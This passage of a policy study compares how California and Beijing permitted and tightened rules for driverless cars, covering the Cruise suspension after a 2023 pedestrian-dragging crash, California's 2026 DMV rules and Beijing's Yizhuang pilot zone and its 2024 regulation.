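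The companies largely set these limits themselves, because each applicant proposed the domain that the DMV then approved. Cruise later cited its restricted start as evidence of its step-by-step approach. A company filed a revised form and paid a $70 fee to extend a driverless testing permit to a new area or type of road. Few companies went through all three stages. In April 2025 the DMV counted 31 companies testing with drivers, six with permission to test without them and three with permission to deploy.

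### A second permission, and no veto for cities

Nuro carried only goods. A company that carried passengers also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport for hire. In 2018 the CPUC created pilot permits that allowed only free rides, and in November 2020 it added deployment permits that allowed fares and rides shared by strangers. An applicant for driverless deployment had to hold the matching DMV permit, operate a representative car in California for at least 30 days, and submit a plan for keeping passengers safe. In June 2022 the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise to carry passengers without a safety driver on selected San Francisco streets at night.

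The DMV regulated how safely the car drove, and the Commission regulated the passenger service. If the DMV suspended a company's deployment permit, the Commission's permission lapsed automatically.

Cities had no equivalent power. Local officials had complained to the DMV that companies began tests on their streets without telling them. The 2017 proposal would have made companies coordinate driverless tests with local authorities. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) records that the final rules replaced this requirement with written notice. The notice had to list the roads, times and number of cars, but the company did not need the city's agreement.

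Los Angeles later asked the Commission to give cities permitting authority over these services. The Commission refused, saying that state law gave it the power to regulate passenger carriers and that it would not delegate that power. It added that cities could still enforce traffic law and local ordinances. Their enforcement power was limited, however, because the power to cite companies for moving violations came only with the DMV's rules of April 2026, as Fredly reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). California's cities could file objections, but they had almost as little power over permits as Arizona's cities.

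### The vote of August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already offer such rides free, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). A refusal would therefore not have taken the cars off the streets. But fares probably affected fleet size, because a company that loses money on every free ride has little reason to run many cars. Cruise had about 300 cars out at night and 100 by day that month, according to the California Globe.

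San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office had objected to both applications. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved the Cruise request, summarises their evidence. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, 911 callers reported 92 separate cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in the street, most of them Cruise cars. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire engine responding to an emergency and run over a fire hose. By 7 August 2023 the city had counted more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars impeded emergency crews, according to the SFMTA, the city's transport agency.

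The city asked for limits on the service rather than a ban. It wanted the Commission to keep the service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, let fleets grow in fixed steps, and publish new measures of readiness before each expansion. It also calculated that both companies' cars were involved in injury collisions more often than human drivers.

The companies replied that they had met the Commission's requirements, that vehicle safety was the DMV's responsibility, and that the city was reopening questions the Commission had settled in 2020. The Commission cited their records in passenger service, which came from the companies' own reports. Cruise had reported five collisions under its paid driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's application, federal reports showed no injury collisions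 in California involving a Waymo car without a safety driver. Dozens of organisations supported the companies, including groups for blind and disabled people. According to *Driverless taxis get the green light in San Francisco* (Carey, 2023), Mayor London Breed welcomed the result. Her city's agencies had opposed it.

The Commission rightly found the city's collision analysis too weak to use. It understood the Waymo figure to rest on two collisions in about 1.9 million miles, or roughly one per million miles. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 3.8 per million miles. In one collision, another driver had hit the Waymo car from behind, and in the other, Waymo reported no contact with its car.

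The Commission's own finding that both companies had "a good safety record" had the same problem with small numbers. A fleet that drives a million miles without injuring anyone could still have a true rate of up to three injury collisions per million miles. Cruise's five collisions also included only those under its paid permit, which covered limited areas at night, so they were poor evidence about daytime traffic downtown. Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged in a press release from the CPUC (2023) that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers.

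The city's evidence on blocked streets and emergency scenes was stronger, and the Commission agreed that such incidents were hazardous. But it called the reports anecdotes and approved both requests, mainly because of its 2020 decision, which set no performance thresholds or sequence for expansion. That decision required a complete application and a reasonable passenger safety plan, which both companies had supplied. Under the Commission's procedures, protesters could not reargue an earlier order or object purely on policy grounds. The Commission also declined to limit hours, areas or fleet size, because the DMV had already approved the companies' domains and had authority over the vehicles' technical safety.

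The 2020 decision was therefore a strong precedent. The Commission adopted it before letting any company charge for driverless rides, and in 2023 used it to exclude objections based on what had happened since. But the decision did not lock the Commission in, because it could have amended the decision or postponed the vote. It had already opened a proceeding in May 2023 to improve its data, but it chose to approve first. When the city asked for an environmental review, the Commission answered that "we need the data this step will generate". This is Collingridge's dilemma, since the regulator could learn the effects of a large service only by allowing one.

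On 16 August, San Francisco (2023) asked the Commission to put Cruise's authorisation on hold. Less than two months later, a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian.

### Where each choice was written

California's rules had several legal layers by August 2023, and officials could change some far more easily than others.

| Feature | Statute | DMV rules and general Commission decisions | Individual permits |
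|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The DMV for vehicles; the Commission for passenger carriers | Cities receive notice of driverless tests | Nothing further |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Testing with a safety driver; the DMV must approve anything more and may write rules capping numbers | Separate driverless testing stage; weight limit; no fares in testing | Streets, hours, speeds and weather |
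| What evidence comes first | Certificates, and testing that satisfies the DMV | Contents of applications; passenger safety plan; no performance thresholds | The company's own data and plans |
| Who answers for violations and harm | $5 million of cover | Acceptable forms of insurance or bond | The company's own policy or bond |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | The DMV may write rules on suspension | Collision and disengagement reports for tests; data reports to the Commission; suspension at once if safety requires it | Nothing further |

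Changing the statute takes a vote of both houses, then either the governor's signature or a second vote to override a veto. The DMV can change its regulations on its own, but it must publish a proposal and consider comments. The driverless rules took more than a year from formal proposal to first use. A permit can change as soon as the regulator approves a company's request.

SB 1298 required a safety driver for ordinary testing, but the legislature had delegated enough authority to the DMV that the agency could create a driverless permit six years later without a new law. The limits on the hours and streets of Cruise's paid service were even easier to remove, because they appeared only in its permits. The Commission agreed that it might need better incident reporting, but this fell under its general rules, and it insisted on a full rulemaking to change them. The companies could therefore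 expand in August 2023 while the new reporting requirements were still under discussion.

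## California: the Cruise suspension and the rules of 2026

Within a week of the Commission's vote, a crash supported San Francisco's warnings about Cruise. On 17 August 2023 a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. The DMV's rules provided for suspending a permit but not for shrinking a fleet, so the department relied on the company's consent.

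### The collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road at Fifth and Market Streets in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The driver of the first car fled.

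Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact, but here it should have stayed where it was. A human driver caused the first impact, but the dragging resulted from a failure of Cruise's software. In November 2023 the company recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the software.

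### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise met DMV officials the day after the collision and showed them a video of it. According to the DMV's suspension order, the recording they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to several agencies, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that the staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. The two accounts differ on what officials saw, but in both, Cruise did not point out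 the dragging, which was the most serious fact about the collision.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations nationwide.

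Cruise repaired the software fault in about five weeks, but the cases over its concealment took much longer to settle. All three of the main penalties from public authorities were for the concealment. The Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024 for withholding information. That September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because the company's crash reports had left out the dragging, and in November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false report.

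These sums were trivial for General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably contributed, since Cruise had not sold a driverless ride in California for more than a year, but GM did not give the collision as its reason.

The DMV already had the power to take the cars off the road under its 2018 rules, and it did so 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full video.

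### AB 1777

Assembly member Phil Ting introduced AB 1777 in January 2024, three months after the collision, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September. The law lets police issue a company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. It requires each notice to identify the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's number plate, and leaves the procedure to DMV regulations. It also sets duties towards emergency services and gives officials a way to order cars out of an area.

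These provisions appear to address problems older than the Cruise collision, although their timing suggests a response to it. Driverless cars had been getting in the way of San Francisco's emergency crews, and police had no way to ticket them. None of the provisions would have kept the Cruise car still after it hit the pedestrian or made the company describe what happened next. The collision may have given the bill urgency, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did for oil spill legislation.

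A companion bill, *CA AB3061*, dealt more directly with disclosure. In its findings, lawmakers argued that the DMV had written its 2018 rules mainly for personal vehicles and that the state needed to update the data it collected. Newsom vetoed the bill, which left the DMV to decide what data to collect.

### Which changes the DMV attributed to incidents

The DMV opened its formal proposal for comment on 25 April 2025, revised it twice, and adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. Some of the pressure to update the rules came before the collision. On 22 September 2023, ten days before it, Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy vehicles and said, as Fredly reported, that the DMV was committed to keeping its rules up to date.

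The table sets out the reasons that the California DMV gave in its 2025 statement of reasons and the accompanying notice.

| Change | Reason the DMV gave | Link to incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of immobilised cars | Cars stopping in the road in 2021 and 2022, and a federal investigation of Cruise opened in December 2022 | Direct, but to events before the collision |
| Notices of noncompliance; emergency response times; geofencing | AB 1777 | Indirect, through the legislature |
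| Partial restrictions on a permit | Some incidents do not call for a full suspension | General; no particular incident named |
| Safety case | Industry best practice; a fuller basis for reviewing applications and incidents | General |
| Minimum mileage for cars | Test data from companies that had already won driverless permits | None |
| Standards for remote staff | Their growing role, the DMV's experience and industry practice | None |
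| Heavy vehicles | A step-by-step approach since 2014; testing already under way in other states | None |

The first row is the clearest case of a rule revised in response to incidents. The DMV named the events, explained that companies had not been required to report them, and created a report to cover them. The explanation discusses Cruise because of its stalled cars, not because one of its cars dragged a woman.

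In August 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to cut its fleet, and in October it suspended two permits outright. Those events may have led it to want partial restrictions, a step between a request and a suspension. This is an inference from the dates, and the DMV's stated reason would fit many other incidents.

### Safety cases and mileage

Under the 2026 rules, a company applying for a permit has to describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description covers 14 subjects, including cybersecurity and maintenance. Two of them relate directly to what went wrong at Cruise: how the company investigates incidents and shares information about them, and what its cars and staff do after a crash.

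Officials at the California DMV can now question each company's argument that its cars are safe, and the department may bring in outside experts to review it. Each company chooses and defends its own methods, so the DMV does not need the common pass-or-fail criteria that had deterred it from independent tests in 2017. Companies still certify that their cars are safe, and the DMV wrote that this approach "preserves the self-certification model".

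The DMV can choose how hard to question an application. The law firm Covington (2026) pointed out that the department decides whether a testing application is "sufficient", and that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that a deployed system must avoid.

Companies must also move through testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment in that order, with a minimum mileage before each step.

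| Type of vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Further driverless miles, before driverless deployment | Miles before a major change to a driverless testing permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy commercial vehicle | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

These distances show that a company has some experience, but they are far too short to show that its cars are safe. If a fleet covered 100,000 miles without an injury collision, its true rate could be as high as 30 per million miles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That is about 30 times the rough figure for Waymo in 2023. The thresholds would not have stopped Cruise either, because it had driven more than a million miles without a safety driver by early 2023. The DMV acknowledged this limitation and wrote that it would not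 rely on the minimum alone.

The 50,000-mile figure is also a small example of how early permits can shape later rules. The DMV derived it from the mileage of companies it had already approved, so the distance the first permit holders happened to drive set the minimum for newcomers. The burden is lighter for established companies, though they too must log test miles before expanding into a new area.

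### Police, firefighters and stalled cars

Police could issue notices of noncompliance from 1 July 2026. The officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the California DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because the car's driving looked dangerous. The DMV's adopted text attaches no fine to a notice, but the department can respond by, for example, demanding video and sensor data or restricting the permit.

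From the same date, companies running light driverless vehicles must staff a dedicated phone line and answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation. Officials near a car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, have it moved as officials direct, or let officials move it.

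Emergency geofencing lets dispatchers, police and firefighters mark out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The final rule gives the company two minutes to send the instruction to its cars but sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The 2025 draft would have required the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, and commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777.

Some of the emergency provisions were not entirely new. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists annual updates to companies' plans for first responders among the highlights, but the department's 2018 statement of reasons shows that companies already had to update the equivalent plan for police at least once a year.

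### Sanctions short of suspension

The DMV can now cut the number of cars a company runs each day, limit the areas, roads or weather in which they operate, shorten their hours, or require a person in the car again. Its announcement also mentioned speed limits. The restriction stays until the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. If there is an "imminent hazard", the department can impose limits at once. A company that objects can get a hearing within 21 days but must comply in the meantime. Under Arizona's statute, the hearing comes before the suspension.

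The DMV's power over deployed cars may have become narrower in one respect. Its 2018 rules allowed immediate suspension if the department judged from the cars' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation", one of the grounds it used against Cruise. The 2026 text replaces this with the imminent-hazard test, which requires a substantial likelihood that severe injury will occur before an investigation can finish. A car that drags a pedestrian would probably meet either standard, but a long series of less serious failures might have met only the old one. The DMV could still respond to such failures with a restriction or with a suspension on 30 days' notice.

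The rules are stronger on disclosure. The DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. It can also suspend a deployment permit, after notice, if a company submits any misleading information or fails to answer an information request. These provisions address Cruise's conduct more closely than anything in AB 1777.

The recording rule still has a gap. It requires a car to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but in October 2023 the crucial events happened after the impact. The DMV can ask for later footage, and a company that withholds it risks its permit, but the rule does not guarantee that the footage exists.

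### New reports for old

Companies must now send the DMV the full crash reports they file with NHTSA, both for test cars and for deployed cars, where the 2018 rules had left a gap. If NHTSA withdraws its reporting order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version. Companies must also report miles driven and immobilised cars, with immobilisations reported monthly for driverless tests and quarterly for deployed cars. When they apply for driverless permits, they must supply data on hard braking.

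California has dropped the annual disengagement reports, and test companies now report only the occasions when a safety driver took over because of a system failure. The California DMV said the old count included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. The industry had opposed expanding the count. The DMV's criticism is reasonable, because the old count could make a cautious company look worse than a reckless one. But the new count depends on the company's judgement of why the driver took over, which outsiders will find hard to check.

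### Heavy trucks

Heavy trucks may now carry freight for pay even during testing, but not oversize loads, bulk liquids or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. Driverless trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. Passenger vehicles under 14,001 pounds with up to 15 seats may operate if a public body or university runs the service or is a partner in it.

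California opened its roads to heavy trucks without an accident prompting the change. At each stage, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 required miles can be driven elsewhere, if the conditions are comparable and the company supplies the same reports. Although California kept trucks out longer than any other state, most of the evidence it uses to judge them can therefore come from states with looser rules.

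The driverless-truck developer Kodiak welcomed the regulatory clarity, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed legal action, and Covington reported that leading state and federal policymakers had promised to overturn or negate the rules. Covington also thought some design requirements, such as the voice device, might intrude on matters reserved for NHTSA.

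### The rules of 2018 and 2026 compared

| Feature | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The DMV; cities receive notice of driverless tests | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them; cities also receive notice of deployment; emergency officials can close an area temporarily |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Light vehicles within an approved domain | Heavy trucks and some small buses as well; the DMV can cut a fleet, area or timetable |
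| What evidence comes first | Company certificates and test data; no minimum mileage | The same, plus a safety case and minimum mileage at each stage |
| Who answers for violations and harm | The company, with $5 million of cover; no procedure for traffic violations by a driverless car | The same cover; police can issue notices to the company, without a fine |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Collision and disengagement reports for tests; defect reports for deployed cars; suspension or revocation | Crash reports for all; regular data on mileage and immobilised cars; restriction, suspension or revocation |

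The DMV's central role and the required insurance amount, both set by the 2012 statute, did not change. That alone does not show lock-in, because there is no sign that legislators wanted to change them and found it too difficult. The evidence and reporting requirements changed most, and the DMV could largely rewrite those itself.

Waymo had a large business in California by 2026, yet the state imposed more duties on it. A model in which each new permit holder makes rules harder to tighten would not have predicted this. The kind of duties imposed partly explains it, since they mostly concern paperwork and staffing. They did not force companies to redesign their cars, and the DMV tended to back down from draft rules that would have.

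Companies had considerable influence over the rules that replaced those of 2018. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the DMV dropped or softened several proposals after receiving comments. It had proposed an indicator to show first responders whether a car was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped, but the final rules require only a light inside the cabin. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, protested that the department had "accepted industry arguments" and that removing the indicator increased hazards for emergency crews. The draft also required a manual override for police and firefighters, which the final rules regulate only if a car has one. The DMV also dropped or softened proposals for one-year testing permits, individual permits for remote assistants, and updates to the safety case within ten days of a major change.

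### The Waymo outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, two days after the comment period on the DMV's first revision closed, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and it promised a software update to help them act more decisively in a power cut. The Commission said it was looking into the incident, and the DMV discussed emergency planning with Waymo and other companies, but neither agency suspended Waymo's permission.

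The main provisions that bear on the outage were already in the proposal of April 2025, so the outage cannot explain them. They include reports of immobilised cars, the 30-second response time, geofencing and the requirements for remote assistants. But the outage did expose a weakness in these provisions. A company must describe how it decides how many remote assistants it needs, but the California DMV set no minimum and no test of whether they could cope with a citywide surge in demand.

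The new reports would also leave out many of the stoppages. A car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely, so a car that blocks a junction until a remote assistant tells it to proceed does not count, however long it waits. This is a sensible way to exclude minor delays to single cars, but it can also exclude delays that are hazardous because hundreds of cars are waiting at the same time.

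### The Commission's separate track

The Commission adopted new data requirements for driverless passenger services in November 2024, 15 months after it approved the expansion in San Francisco without them. It opened a broader rulemaking in August 2025, and Waymo and Tesla were still filing comments in early 2026. The DMV's April rules did not change the Commission's requirements, as Covington noted, so a robotaxi company still needs permission from both agencies. San Francisco cannot refuse a company a permit, although it can now order the cars away from a fire.

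## Beijing: from test plates in one district to a city regulation

Beijing's city government issued its own permits for driverless cars, whereas San Francisco had to argue with two state agencies about the cars on its streets. Beijing let one southern suburb, Yizhuang, go further than the rest of the city. Much of what officials tried there went into the driverless-car regulation that the standing committee of Beijing's legislature passed on 31 December 2024.

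### The first test plates

Beijing's transport, traffic police and economic departments issued China's first rules for testing driverless cars on public roads in December 2017. Under the city government's *Guiding Opinions on Road Tests of Autonomous Vehicles*, a joint body of the three departments decided on applications, advised by an expert panel. A company had to insure each car for at least 5 million yuan (about $750,000) and provide a test driver who could take over at any moment. Each car also had to pass a technical assessment on a closed track, as Xinhua reported in *Beijing gives green light for self-driving car road tests* (2017). A company could apply for at most five cars at a time, according to China Daily's *Rearview mirror* (2018).

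The test driver counted as the driver under traffic law and was personally responsible for violations and crashes, even if the automated system was driving. The company had 24 hours after a crash to hand over the car's data. If a test car was even partly to blame for a serious accident, officials had to suspend the company, which then returned all its plates and applied again.

In early 2018 the departments published criteria for the track tests. They graded cars by the complexity of the traffic they could handle, and graded public roads to match. California had rejected independent tests in 2017 because it doubted that testers would apply them consistently. Beijing's testers could also apply the criteria inconsistently, but the results gave officials evidence beyond a company's own claims.

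Conventus Law (2018) expected Beijing's trial rules to influence those of other cities and perhaps the whole country. By December 2018 the national industry ministry had selected the grading method as a model standard to promote across China, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2018 Work Report on Road Tests of Autonomous Vehicles*. Officials were still learning how their rules worked mostly by watching one internet company, Baidu. The same report shows that eight companies had received plates for 56 cars, but 45 of the cars belonged to Baidu, which drove 91 per cent of the 153,565 km.

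### What a permit required

The city revised its detailed rules several times. The 2020 version, the economy bureau's *Implementing Rules for Road Tests of Autonomous Vehicles*, required a company's cars to drive a combined 5,000 km on a closed track, and at least 100 km each. An outside organisation appointed by the joint body then checked the documents, inspected the cars and connected them to a monitoring platform, which received their location, driving mode and camera images as they drove. Experts watched a demonstration and gave an opinion. If the joint body approved, the company took the two-year approval to the traffic police and collected temporary plates.

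The first batch was still limited to five cars. A company could apply for a larger batch after 5,000 km on public roads and a year without an accident that was mainly its fault. To carry passengers or take the driver out of the driver's seat, it needed further approvals, each with its own minimum mileage.

| Permission under the 2020 rules | Road mileage required first | Who had to supervise |
|---|---|---|
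| Carry the company's own staff | 20,000 km of general tests | A driver at the wheel and a test engineer |
| Carry volunteers from the public | 50,000 km in the previous stage | The same |
| Carry volunteers without an engineer | 100,000 km in the previous stage | A driver at the wheel, if the volunteers agreed in writing |
| Leave the driver's seat empty | 30,000 km of road tests | One driver per car, in another seat or at a remote console |

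Beijing therefore had minimum mileages about six years before California adopted them. Like California's, they were too low to prove that a car was safe. Officials probably learned more from the track tests, expert review and live monitoring.

The rules also covered who counted as the driver when the driver's seat was empty. One test driver signed the test plan before each trip, and the police treated that person as the driver even if they were in a control room. The company had to promise to pay any damages its driver owed.

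### A zone that could write its own rules

In September 2020 Beijing opened a "high-level autonomous driving demonstration zone" in Yizhuang. In April 2021 it added a "policy pioneer zone" covering 225 square kilometres of Yizhuang, Daxing airport and about 143 kilometres of expressways. The economy bureau's *Overall Plan for the Policy Pioneer Zone* let the zone write and apply its own rules for tests, decide how many cars its roads could take, and set terms for paid services. The committee that runs Yizhuang's development area handled the administration and led the project jointly with the bureau.

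The zone's officials could change permit conditions without legislation because no legislature had set them. The conditions were set out in administrative policy documents, most of them marked "trial", and the city government had approved the plan that let the officials write them. But the police still handled traffic enforcement, and the zone needed the city government's consent to expand and had to ask national ministries before exempting companies from certain tests.

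Yu, Zhu and Zheng argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that such documents are easy to adjust but unstable, and that they give companies little protection if a dispute reaches court. It is also doubtful whether officials may use them to impose new obligations. Baidu and the technology company Huawei helped fund the research and stood to gain from a firmer legal basis, though the legal weakness exists regardless of who funded the work.

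The Yizhuang development area's *Explanation of the Overall Plan* (2021) said the zone was meant to try measures that differed from citywide policy and quickly produce experience that others could copy. It also pointed out that the United States already let robotaxi companies charge fares. So competition with other places shaped policy in Beijing, as it did in Arizona.

### Emptying the car by stages

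In November 2021 the zone's office let Baidu and the start-up Pony.ai charge fares for rides in up to 100 cars across 60 square kilometres of Yizhuang. The companies could set their own prices but had to explain them to passengers first, and they needed approval to send the data they collected out of China, according to Huanqiu's *China's First Commercial Autonomous Driving Pilot Opens in Beijing*. Kong Lei, the head of the office, told Xinhua that the conditions for a commercial trial had been met, and cited almost 3 million km of testing (*Beijing launches first commercial trial of self-driving vehicle*, 2021).

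On 28 April 2022 the office gave Baidu and Pony AI permits to carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat. Fan (2022) reports in *Beijing approves nation's first driverless robotaxi permits* that the permits covered 14 cars in a 60-square-kilometre area, each with a supervisor in the front passenger seat. Ten of the cars were Baidu's, according to CGTN's *Baidu, Pony AI granted China's first driverless robotaxi permits in Beijing*. Baidu ran them only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. and did not charge passengers, although it could already charge for rides with a safety driver. It planned to add 30 more cars.

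Beijing next let companies take the supervisor out of the car. APAS's *Auto News* (2023), a digest by a Hong Kong research centre, lists a report of 10 July 2023 that the city had opened a commercial pilot in which the cars carried no company staff.

In early 2024 the zone's office approved a route to Daxing airport that included 40 km of expressway. People's Daily reported in *Robotaxis Get Green Light for Airport Run* (2024) that the companies had to put a person back behind the wheel there. Baidu was already running cars with no one inside elsewhere in the city.

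Officials thus loosened one condition at a time and often kept others tight to compensate. The first cars with an empty driver's seat ran in a small fleet, and the first cars on an expressway route carried a safety driver. Adding supervision was therefore easier than the general theory of early permits would suggest. Each condition applied to a particular road and stage, so a stricter condition on a new route did not disrupt a service that a company had already built.

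By January 2025 the zone had issued road-test permits to 33 companies for almost 900 vehicles (James, 2025, *Beijing introduces new regulations to promote autonomous driving*).

### The regulation

The economy bureau began work on legislation in 2022 and published a draft in June 2024. The final text, the Beijing legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2024), took effect on 1 April 2025 and covers cars at Level 3 and above.

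| Feature | Earlier city and zone practice | Regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A joint body for city tests; the zone's office for services in the zone | The economy bureau for tests; the transport commission for services; the city government for areas | Altered |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Areas and fleets widened by stages | The same method, with a total number of vehicles for each use; private cars added | Codified and extended |
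| What evidence comes first | Track tests, minimum mileage and expert review | Road tests, then trials with people or goods, then a safety assessment before any service | Order codified; mileages left to later measures |
| Who answers for violations and harm | The test driver, with the company paying damages | National traffic law; compulsory insurance, but no sum | Left open |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Data within 24 hours; suspension after serious accidents | Prompt report to the police; accident analysis on request; fines, and termination in one case | Partly altered; details left open |

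The codified part is mainly a method for moving from tests to services. A company tests its cars, then tries them with people or goods on board, then applies for a "road application pilot", which covers services such as taxis and deliveries. The transport commission and other departments open each use in stages and area by area. Companies that have tested elsewhere in China can get a simpler procedure, an idea from the zone's 2021 plan.

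The regulation also requires the economy bureau to publish a yearly evaluation, which the city can use to redraw the permitted areas or improve its policies. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, though the bureau is also responsible for promoting the industry.

The largest change is to the zone, which the regulation never mentions. Under the Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's earlier *Measures for Managing Test Roads*, district governments and the Yizhuang committee selected test roads and reported them to the joint body. Now city departments propose the areas and the city government approves them. The June 2024 draft, *Beijing Autonomous Vehicle Regulation (Draft for Comment)*, would have let departments delegate their work to an organisation with practical experience of managing such programmes, which would have suited the zone's office. It also included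 a regulatory sandbox (a protected space for trying new products) and a separate stage for services that charge fares. The final regulation contains none of these provisions. Their removal leaves the zone's office without a guaranteed role, though it does not abolish the zone.

Another change let companies do more. Beijing Daily's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation to Take Effect on 1 April 2025* (2024) reports that lawmakers added private cars to the regulation after the draft, provided the model is in the national vehicle catalogue and meets national conditions.

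The fines are new but small, so for a robotaxi company the penalty that matters is losing permission. A company that runs a service without permission loses its illegal income and may be fined between 30,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). A company that fails to maintain and inspect its cars and refuses to correct this is fined no more than 30,000 yuan, but officials must end its pilot if the consequences are serious.

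### What the city left for later

The regulation neither codifies nor forbids the zone's best-known innovation, the car with no safety officer inside. Companies must provide safety officers and staff who monitor the cars from a control platform "according to the rules", but the regulation does not specify whether a safety officer must sit in the car or how many cars one person may monitor. Departments can therefore keep changing the most important condition of a robotaxi permit without another vote.

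The agencies also have to decide how long a service permit lasts, what requirements operators must meet and how safety is assessed. The regulation requires regular inspections by an approved testing body. James describes these as annual, but the text sets no interval. It also gives no general rule for suspending a company after a crash. Like California's 2012 law, the regulation leaves most of the conditions to the agencies.

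Liability is missing from the regulation for another reason. An official of the Beijing legislature's legal commission told Beijing Daily that liability for traffic accidents was a matter for national law and that the city could not legislate on it. The draft would have made the car's owner or manager pay when a self-driving car was at fault, and let them recover the money from a manufacturer or seller responsible for the fault. Shenzhen had already made owners or managers responsible, but in a law passed under the special powers of an economic zone. Beijing also does not fully control the pace of new permits, since China halted them nationally after an outage in Wuhan in 2026.

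### Why the pilot became the law

Lawmakers may have kept the zone's approach because companies and officials had invested too much in it to abandon it, or because the city had meant the pilot to serve as a draft of its law. The dates favour the second explanation. The April 2021 plan already called for practices that could be copied, first across Beijing, and no company in the zone had yet charged a fare. Work on the legislation began the following year, when 14 vehicles had permits to run with an empty driver's seat, so few companies had much to lose from a different system.

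The legislature's legal commission gave a similar account, describing the regulation as a way to "further fix" Beijing's practical experience and to solve problems that were holding back new uses, according to Chen (2024), in *Beijing Passes Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*. Neither that statement nor the official explanation of 2021 cites an accident.

By 2024 the city had installed roadside equipment for driverless cars across 600 square kilometres, as Xinhua reported in *Beijing Passes Regulations to Support, Govern Autonomous Driving Technologies* (2025). The city government's *Guiding Opinions on High-Precision Map Pilots* also tied permission to collect detailed map data to the zone's boundaries, so the permitted area grew with the zone. Both would make it expensive to move the industry out of the zone. But they did not stop lawmakers from reassigning the power to grant permits, and there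 is no sign that officials preferred a different system and rejected it as too costly. Although the staged method is a strong precedent, it therefore does not pass the third test of lock-in.

The economy bureau helped lead the zone and then drafted the regulation, so it was judging its own experiment. It had also committed to spreading the results before there were any. A pilot designed this way, as a draft of later regulation, is useful for finding out how to make a policy work but less likely to show that the city should have chosen another one.

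Permit holders also help write the later measures. Baidu and Pony.ai are among the organisations that worked on a city standard for track tests, according to the city government's *Drafting Note on the Closed-Track Test Standard for Passenger Cars*. Their experience is useful, but a company that helps write a test can fit it to the cars it already has. Newcomers would then have to meet a standard built around the first permit holders, as with California's minimum mileage.

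## Shenzhen: China's first driverless-vehicle law and its 2026 amendment

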